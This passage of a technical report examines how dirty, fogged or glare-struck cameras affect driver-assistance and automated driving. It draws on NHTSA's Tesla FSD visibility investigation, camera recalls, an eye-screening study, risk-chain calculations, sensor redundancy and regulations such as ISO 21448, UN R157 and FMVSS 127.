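None of the nine crashes is evidence about a dirty lens. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne material or light sources that stop the system from classifying objects properly. In a footnote, it says a vehicle may be able to clear general rain with wipers and darkness with headlights. Mud that a wiper or washer can remove would therefore fall outside the definition.

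The crashes show that a camera system in everyday use can lose much of its input without warning the driver in time. The same failure could happen with a dirty lens, but not necessarily as often. Mud and fog affect the picture differently, so the same software might detect one better than the other.

Dirt and glare can also combine, since a greasy film produces more haze in brighter light. A crash that appears to be caused by glare might therefore be partly due to a film on the windscreen in front of the camera. NHTSA's summaries don't describe the condition of the glass in any of the nine cases, so this is only a possibility.

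The July letter touches on lens dirt once, where NHTSA asks about "improved camera cleaning" and the handling of blocked views, which Tesla had mentioned in its December 2024 release notes.

### Clouded lenses and failed heaters

Recalls offer more direct evidence of lens faults. In August 2022, Ford recalled 277,040 of its 2017 to 2020 Super Duty trucks and Lincoln Continentals because the anti-reflective coating on the camera lens could deteriorate and make the reversing picture foggy (*Cloudy camera lens may reduce rear visibility*, 2022).

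This fault resembles a smudge that washing can't remove. It develops over years, so testing a new camera wouldn't reveal it.

The 277,040 vehicles are those that might have the fault, so the figure is not a count of cloudy lenses. By the third quarter of 2023, Ford had counted 27,937 vehicles as remedied, according to NHTSA (2025), and the share remedied later rose to about 60 per cent. These are not counts of cloudy lenses either, because the official definition of "remedied" includes vehicles that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair.

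Recalls also leave out some faults of the same kind. Under Ford's *Customer Satisfaction Program 22M03* (2023), dealers replace foggy front and side cameras on a range of models, including the Lincoln Navigator and the 2020 Ford Explorer. The replacement is free for 10 years or 150,000 miles, whichever comes first. Because this is a goodwill programme and not a recall, a search limited to recalls would find the cloudy rear cameras but miss the front and side ones. Ford probably didn't have to issue a recall because US safety rules require a clear view behind the car but don't require front or side cameras.

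The risk stated in the Ford recall is that the driver can't see what is behind the vehicle. A driver can at least see that the screen is foggy and turn round to look. Neither Ford record contains a measurement of how the haze affects a detector.

Faults unrelated to the lens can also cause a poor image. Transport Canada describes another Ford recall in which a corroded electronic module could degrade the reversing camera's image or remove it completely. A count of complaints about "bad camera image" would include both such faults and cloudy lenses.

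Equipment meant to keep the glass clear can fail too. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-212* (2024) records that Volkswagen's US company recalled 19 vehicles because the heating element on the front camera could overheat. Tessie's *VCFRONT_a354_windshieldCameraHeaterUndercurrent* describes a fault that is more worrying for a monitoring system, because the driver sees no message. If the heater for a Tesla's windscreen camera draws too little current, the car switches the heater off until the car next goes to sleep. On a cold, damp morning, the camera may then stay fogged without the driver knowing why. Tessie, an app for Tesla owners, puts the incidence below 0.01 per cent but doesn't explain what that is a percentage of.

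Drivers more easily notice the opposite problem, when a safety system switches itself off. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11696258* (2025) reproduces a complaint from the owner of a 2024 Hyundai Sonata, who says that slight morning dew or fog on the windscreen switches off the collision warning and brings up the message "Camera Obscured". The owner considers the warning a defect and says their 2023 Hyundai Elantra never did this. This is a single unverified complaint, but a rare public record of a car detecting water in front of its camera.

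Drivers are likely to complain more about false or annoying alarms than about missing ones, because they can't report a missing alarm unless something else goes wrong. NHTSA lists no consumer complaints as a basis for its engineering analysis of FSD.

### How often lenses get dirty in use

A safety engineer would most like to know for what share of driving time a camera's lens is dirty, split by season, type of road and position on the car, but none of the records above gives that figure. Valeo's large collections of soiled images can't supply it either, because the drivers deliberately put much of the dirt on the lenses. Valeo's researchers call soiling a relatively rare event, which may well be true, but "rare" could mean anything from an hour a year to an hour a week.

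Robotaxi operators are well placed to measure how dirt affects their sensors because their cars return to depots where staff can inspect and clean them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, also fits small wipers to some of its sensors. Such equipment shows that the operator expects dirt and water to be a problem, but not how often the wipers run, how often they fail to clear the view, or how many trips end early because of a dirty sensor.

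The necessary log would simply record, for each camera, when the car's monitor flagged the lens as dirty, when the car washed it, and whether the picture improved. Operators would also have to inspect some lenses that the monitor had not flagged, because the log would otherwise omit the dirt that the monitor missed. Figures from a robotaxi fleet would still not apply directly to private cars, whose owners may not clean a camera for months.

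### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

Google developed software that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*. In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 photographs, and the software rejected 393 (21 per cent) because their quality was too poor to grade.

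The main problem was room lighting rather than dirt on the lens. A good photograph of the eye needs a dark room so that the pupil opens wide, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken. The software sometimes rejected a photograph because of a small blurred or dark area, even when a nurse could see the rest of the eye clearly.

Rejecting a bad picture is safer than guessing, but under the study's rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist, which could mean travelling to another hospital and taking time off work. If each patient needs one good photograph of each eye, and each photograph has an independent 21 per cent chance of failing, 38 per cent of patients will have at least one failure. The real share would be lower if failures tended to affect both eyes of the same patient.

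The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists would review ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial in Thailand that analysed 7,651 patients. The software detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 per cent for specialists who read the same photographs. In 2024, Google licensed the software to companies in Thailand and India.

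The eye software in the clinics rejected many poor photographs, which delayed care, whereas FSD in the Tesla crashes kept driving on poor images. The clinic study also gives a true rejection rate, because Beede and colleagues knew how many photographs the nurses had submitted.

### Why nine crashes don't give a rate

The number of miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust, which would be the equivalent of the 1,838 photographs, is not public. Suppose FSD covered 5 billion miles in the period of the nine crashes. If 1 per cent of those miles were in such conditions, there was one crash for every 5.6 million miles driven in them. If the share was 0.1 per cent, there was one for every 560,000. A comparison with human drivers would also need their crash rate in the same conditions.

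Counts of vehicles and customers are poor substitutes for mileage. Tesla had 1.74 million active FSD customers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), but some of them use it daily and others hardly at all, and some live outside the United States. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode in its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), and for similar figures again in July 2026. Those figures would help a lot, although NHTSA did not ask Tesla in either request to separate the miles driven in poor visibility.

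Even with perfect mileage data, nine crashes are too few to give a precise crash rate. If crashes happen independently, the 95 per cent interval for the long-run average behind a count of nine runs from about 4 to 17.

The count of nine is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) separately questions Tesla about numerous crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. NHTSA has also narrowed its definition of an FSD crash. In 2024, it asked for crashes in which FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, but by July 2026 it had shortened this to 15 seconds.

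Crash records also can't show how often the warnings work. Suppose drivers get a timely warning on 9,900 of 10,000 drives into fog, and there is one crash on those drives and nine on the other 100. An investigator who looked only at the ten crashes would find that the warning had failed in 90 per cent of them, although it had worked on 99 per cent of the drives. NHTSA's finding that warnings were late or absent is serious because people were hurt, but it doesn't measure how reliable the system is.

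### Why the cause needs the vehicle's own data

Public crash reports often omit details that outsiders need to explain a crash. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which another vehicle hit a stopped Tesla from behind on a motorway. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on and the speed was zero, but withheld the description of each crash and the software version. The car might have braked for an object that wasn't there, which a detector might report when the lens is wet. The driver might equally have fallen ill or asleep. Readers can't even tell from the public reports whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system.

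ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto* cites a count by Electrek in which Tesla withheld such details in 99.9 per cent of its reports, while Ford, GM, Honda and Toyota withheld almost nothing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same concern about three other deaths. These cases shouldn't be counted as camera failures because no public evidence connects them with poor visibility.

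A driver's account isn't enough either. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two police officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. The car's logs could show whether it was.

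Video would be the most useful evidence about a suspected lens fault. An investigator could compare the last frames before a crash with frames from earlier in the drive. A patch in the same place in both would suggest a problem with the glass, while haze that appeared only as the car entered a dust cloud would suggest dust in the air. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the available video of each crash.

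## How the evidence enters a safety argument

A manufacturer has to judge how dangerous a car is before it goes on sale. Engineers call the written case for that judgement a safety argument. It makes a claim about how much risk remains and gives evidence for each step of the reasoning.

Most of the tests described so far report mAP, which treats every frame separately. Risk depends on how often the car fails to respond to something it is about to hit, so a fall in mAP does not by itself show how much the risk has risen. In the earlier example, both faults halved recall, but mud that hid the same people throughout was about 500 times as likely as random misses to make the detector miss a pedestrian ten times in a row.

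A safety argument has to connect the detector's errors to events on the road. For a soiled lens, the chain is:

missed hazards per hour = S × U × H × M × N

- S is the share of driving time with a soiled lens.
- U is the share of that time when the soiling monitor fails to raise an alarm.
- H is the number of hazards per hour in those conditions. A hazard here is a situation that ends in a crash unless someone or something brakes or steers.
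- M is the share of hazards that the detector misses for so long that the car can't respond in time.
- N is the share of those misses that nothing else catches, such as a driver or another sensor.

### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose the lens is soiled for 1 per cent of driving time and one hazard appears every 100 hours. The detector misses 0.1 per cent of hazards through a clean lens and 20 per cent through a soiled one. Nothing else catches its errors. All these figures are invented. Over 100,000 hours of driving, they give:

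| | Clean lens | Soiled lens, no monitor | Soiled lens, monitor fails to flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 99,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Hazards | 990 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Share missed | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed hazards | about 1 | 2 | 0.1 |

The last column assumes that a monitor catches 95 per cent of soiling and that the car then responds safely. Under these assumptions, misses from soiled driving fall from 2 to 0.1, and total misses fall from about 3 to 1.1.

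Without the monitor, the 1 per cent of driving done with a dirty lens produces two-thirds of the missed hazards. Even if the lens were dirty for only 0.5 per cent of the time, or one hour in 200, driving with a dirty lens would cause as many misses as driving with a clean one. Calling soiling "rare" is therefore not enough to show that a manufacturer can ignore it.

Slowing down or stopping on a motorway can itself cause a crash, so "responds safely" is an assumption. The monitor prevents 1.9 missed hazards, but suppose it also raises one false alarm every 100 clean hours, or 990 in total. If more than about 1 in 520 of the resulting slowdowns causes an equally serious crash, the monitor does more harm than good.

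Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when the links depend on each other. Suppose half the soiling is mud and half is water. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the mud and 91 per cent of the water, an average of 95. The detector misses 5 per cent of hazards behind mud and 35 per cent behind water, an average of 20. The missed hazards come to 0.16, rather than the 0.1 given by the averages, because the monitor is weakest against the soiling that does the most damage. Real monitors are also worse at recognising water than mud. Hazards may also be more common when the lens is soiled, since those hours are often dark and wet.

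### Which inputs researchers have measured

The public evidence covers the links very unevenly:

| Link | Invented figure | Nearest public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a soiled lens | 1% | No figure from vehicles in ordinary use |
| Soiling that the monitor misses | 5% | Valeo's tests on single frames |
| Hazards while the lens is soiled | 1 per 100 hours | Crash statistics, which omit hazards that ended safely |
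| Hazards that the detector misses | 0.1% clean, 20% soiled | Scores on single frames, and a few tests of whole cars |
| Misses that nothing else catches | All of them | No general figure |

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) includes a table of 2019 crashes in which a light vehicle ran into the one ahead. The table lists the weather but not the state of any camera lens. About 72 per cent of the fatal crashes happened in clear weather, 14 per cent in cloudy weather and 14 per cent in all other conditions.

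Tests of whole cars are the best guide to the share of hazards missed, because they test braking as well as detection. The 33 per cent collision rate in the American Automobile Association's water-jet test is not far from the invented figure of 20 per cent, though a constant jet of water isn't typical soiling.

The figure of 0.1 per cent for clean lenses may be too optimistic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by US insurers, tested automatic braking against a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. NHTSA reported in November 2024 that the share of vehicles that avoided the target in every run rose from 10 per cent for the 2023 model year to 56 per cent for 2024. These are shares of vehicles, not runs, so they can't be converted into a miss rate, but many cars with clean lenses evidently still hit the target at least once.

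Measuring the links one at a time takes far less driving than measuring the final result. To show with 95 per cent confidence that lens soiling adds fewer than 2 missed hazards per 100,000 hours of driving, a manufacturer's fleet would have to drive about 150,000 hours without a single such miss. At 50 km/h, that is 7.5 million kilometres, nearly all of it with clean lenses. Engineers could instead stage 100 hazards in front of soiled cameras on a test track. If the car missed 20 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate would run from about 13 to 29 per cent, which is precise enough to use in the chain.

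Track tests can't measure how much of the time lenses are soiled in normal use, and the estimated number of missed hazards is proportional to that share. If the true share is 5 per cent instead of 1, the estimate rises from 2 missed hazards to 10.

### When one splash covers two cameras

A second camera could reduce the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on whether the two cameras' faults are independent. If they are, and each camera is blind for 1 per cent of the time, both are blind at the same time for 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent of the time, which is 10 hours in 100,000.

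But a lorry's spray can cover both lenses at once. This is a common-cause failure, one event that disables several supposedly independent parts. Reliability engineers often describe it with a number β, the share of each part's failures that also disable the other part. If p is the share of time that each camera is blind, then approximately

both blind = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 1 per cent and β at 0.3, the result is 0.305 per cent, or 305 hours in 100,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would have understated this by a factor of 30. Shared splashes account for almost all of the total, so a third camera in the same housing would help very little if the same splash covered it too.

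To lower β, engineers have to reduce the chance that the cameras get dirty together. That chance is lower for a camera behind the wiped part of the windscreen and another in the side mirror than for two side by side on the bumper. The cleaning systems also need to be separate, because if one pump supplies every washer nozzle, a frozen pipe disables them all.

Software failures can also have a common cause. Two cameras may have separate monitors, but if both monitors were trained on the same pictures, both may fail to recognise a thin film of grease, and moving one camera would not fix that.

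### What radar and lidar add

Radar measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. Car radars commonly work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 mm. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, much larger than the wavelength of visible light but much smaller than the radar's. Fog that hides a car from a camera therefore barely weakens the radar signal. Dust in the air has little effect for the same reason.

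Radar locates objects less finely than a camera does and can't detect the text on a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Stationary metal, such as a bridge or a drain cover, can return a strong echo that looks like a stopped car. Water absorbs radio waves at the radar's frequency, so a layer of wet snow over the sensor can badly weaken its signal. Heavy slush on the front of a car could block both the radar and a camera beside it, so β is lower for this pair but not zero.

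Lidar uses light, so mud blocks it much as it blocks a camera, and in the wind tunnel tests, water on its cover also affected it. Its advantages over a camera are that it measures distance directly, supplies its own light, and often sits on the roof, away from the dirtiest spray.

A second type of sensor doesn't need to recognise everything to be useful. If it detects something large and stationary 60 m ahead, that is enough reason to brake, even if the object can't be identified.

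### The case for using cameras alone

Tesla moved to a vision-only system in 2021. Supporters argue that extra sensors create conflicts. If the radar detects an object and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose which sensor to rely on.

No simple rule for combining sensors minimises both missed hazards and false alarms. Suppose a camera misses 20 per cent of hazards, a radar misses 10 per cent, and their misses are independent. A car that brakes when either reports an object misses only 2 per cent of hazards, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. A car that brakes only when both agree has very few false alarms but misses 28 per cent of hazards, more than it would with the camera alone.

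False alarms can be dangerous. Land Line's *NHTSA* article on the braking rule reports that truck drivers have complained of automatic brakes reacting to overpass shadows or to guardrails on bends. NHTSA's investigation of some Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and in some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane.

The reply is that the state of the lens helps to settle the conflict. Suppose that only one in ten of the radar's alarms is real, and that the camera never reports an object that isn't there. The radar raises an alarm and the camera shows an empty road. With the miss rates from the worked example, the chance that the object is real depends heavily on the lens:

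| Camera lens | Hazards the camera misses | Chance that the radar alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Soiled | 20% | 1 in 46 |
| Mud over the exact spot | 100% | 1 in 10 |

With a clean lens, the car can safely ignore the radar, which is the basic argument for camera-only designs. When mud covers the part of the lens facing the spot where the radar reports an obstacle, the camera provides no information about that spot, and the car should give the radar's alarm full weight. Even a 1 in 10 chance that the obstacle is real justifies at least slowing down. Camera-only designs avoid conflicts between the two sensors, but they also lose the radar data, which would be most valuable when the lens is dirty.

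The other argument, cost, is fairly weak for radar. In May 2024, NHTSA estimated that 5 per cent of new US light vehicles would need a radar as a second sensor to meet its braking rule, at a total of $71.86 million a year in 2020 dollars. If Americans buy about 16 million such vehicles a year, that is roughly $90 for each vehicle that needs one. The estimate covers meeting the rule's tests, not driving through fog without a human driver's help, and a lidar costs more. Every sensor also needs its own cleaning, calibration and repair.

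In the worked example, a radar that caught half the missed hazards would cut the misses from soiled driving from 2 to 1, while the monitor cut them to 0.1. On those invented figures, a good monitor is the better choice. But the comparison leaves out what happens after the alarm, when a car whose cameras are all covered still has to find its way to a stop.

NHTSA's investigation of the Tesla visibility crashes may produce better evidence. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change, and for the greatest distance at which the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also says the "Radar Saves Us" document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system.

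### Who takes over, and how quickly

A warning is only useful if something safe follows it. The mildest response is to slow down until the car can stop within the distance it can still see. If that distance is d, the speed v has to satisfy

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car that can see 40 m ahead can travel at about 73 km/h. If it can see only 15 m, the limit is about 41 km/h.

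This works for blur, because nearby objects stay visible when distant ones don't, but it works badly for mud. A patch of mud over the middle of the picture can hide a pedestrian at 15 m as well as at 40 m, so there is no distance within which the car's view is reliable.

If the car hands control to a driver who was doing something else, the 1.5 seconds allowed in the earlier braking example may be far too short. A driver who was reading a message must first look up and work out what is happening, and may brake before knowing whether to steer.

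*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. When the car asks the driver to take over, the driver normally gets at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop by itself, though it may start at once after a severe failure. The regulation also requires any on-board screen the driver was using for something else to switch off as soon as the request begins, which gives the driver a reason to look up.

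At 130 km/h, a car that gives its driver 10 seconds to take over travels 361 m in that time. If a splash has just covered its only forward camera, the car has to cover that distance using its memory of the road and whatever its other sensors provide. It could brake immediately instead, but at a moderate 4 metres per second squared it would take 9 seconds and 163 m to stop, and another vehicle could move into its path in the meantime. The car therefore needs a second source of information that the same splash is unlikely to block.

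A robotaxi with degraded cameras still has to use them to find a safe place to stop, and a remote operator who sees the same images may not be able to help. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what braking or steering FSD does as it switches off. The answer matters much more in a car with nobody at the wheel.

US rules still largely assume a human driver. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal that would require the warning lamp for faulty brakes to be visible from every passenger seat in vehicles without manual controls. A similar lamp for a blocked camera would inform passengers who could not brake themselves. The standards for defrosting and wiping windscreens also assume a driver, since they protect a human driver's view. In March 2026, NHTSA proposed adapting them to automated vehicles in *Modernization of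 FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104*.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a broken part

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard for hazards that arise even though no component has failed. Engineers call this subject the safety of the intended functionality.

The standard distinguishes a triggering condition, such as mud on the cover glass, from the performance limitation it exposes, such as the detector's inability to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. Engineers have to find such pairs, estimate the risk, and improve the design or restrict where and when the system may operate. For example, a car could keep automated driving disabled until it has washed a dirty lens.

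ISO 21448 also classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Mud over the centre of the picture is a known hazard. A film of grease that causes trouble only when a low sun strikes it at one angle may remain unknown until a driver encounters it. Tests with real dirt are valuable because they can reveal combinations nobody thought to simulate.

The manufacturer sets its own criterion for acceptable risk and has to justify it. The standard does not specify how much mud a camera must tolerate or what share of soiling a monitor must detect. The risk chain above fits the standard, but a manufacturer could get a reassuring result by assuming a low value for the share of driving done with a soiled lens, which has not been measured.

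### UN Regulation 157 and automated lane keeping

Regulation 157 has legal force in the countries that apply it. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties and gives 22 January 2021 as the date the regulation entered into force. The United States is not a party. The first version limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) notes that the amendments also added rules for changing lanes and for the manoeuvre that stops the car when the driver doesn't respond.

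The regulation sets a minimum distance at which the car must detect what is ahead. Manufacturers also need a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that reduce how far ahead the car can detect things. They describe the strategy, and an approved testing body assesses it.

A dirty lens that shortens the detection distance would fall within the purpose of these requirements. But the regulation doesn't specify how much mud or water to put on a sensor, or how quickly the car must detect it. Two testing bodies could therefore test similar cars using very different amounts of dirt.

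The higher speed limit makes the missing figure more important. A car at 130 km/h has nearly five times as much kinetic energy as one at 60 km/h, so it needs nearly five times the braking distance. A film that hides only the most distant part of the view could therefore be harmful under the new limit even if it was harmless under the old one.

### FMVSS 127 and automatic braking

The US standard, FMVSS 127, is the most explicit of the three about blocked sensors. It requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that works for a vehicle ahead at 10 to 145 km/h and for pedestrians at 10 to 73 km/h. According to NHTSA, the vehicle must also detect malfunctions, "including performance degradation caused solely by sensor obstructions". It must light a warning if the braking system no longer meets the standard.

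Manufacturers asked NHTSA to make the requirement's terms clearer and add a test procedure. NHTSA refused in November 2024, saying the requirement already satisfied the law. The manufacturers had a point, because without a test procedure each company can choose what dirt to use when checking its own cars.

The standard does imply a threshold, however. The warning is due once the car would fail the standard's braking tests, which it passes only if it doesn't touch the target. A laboratory could add mud in small steps, run the pedestrian test at each step, and check whether the warning came on before the first collision. It wouldn't need to decide in advance how much mud counts as "dirty".

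The standard's dates are unsettled. NHTSA postponed the effective date of the November 2024 amendments from 27 January to 20 March 2025. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the carmakers' trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since February 2025. Most manufacturers still have until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small ones have an extra year.

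NHTSA now wants to move both deadlines back two years, to 2031 and 2032. It announced this on 24 November 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The change is still a proposal, although some press reports treat it as settled. Citing preliminary tests on 2025 models, NHTSA says current systems don't consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

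The same proposal would add procedures to verify that a car can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. This partly reverses the 2024 refusal. The announcement doesn't mention dirt or covered sensors. An engineer could satisfy a general malfunction test by unplugging a camera, and a missing picture is much easier to detect than a blurred one.

None of the three currently sets a measurable soiling test. A useful test would need a pass mark and many kinds of soiling. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor catches 95 per cent of soiling, a laboratory would have to test the monitor on 59 samples of soiling, and it would have to catch every one. The samples would also have to represent the mud, water and grease that cars collect in use, so choosing them requires the same fleet data that is missing from the risk chain.
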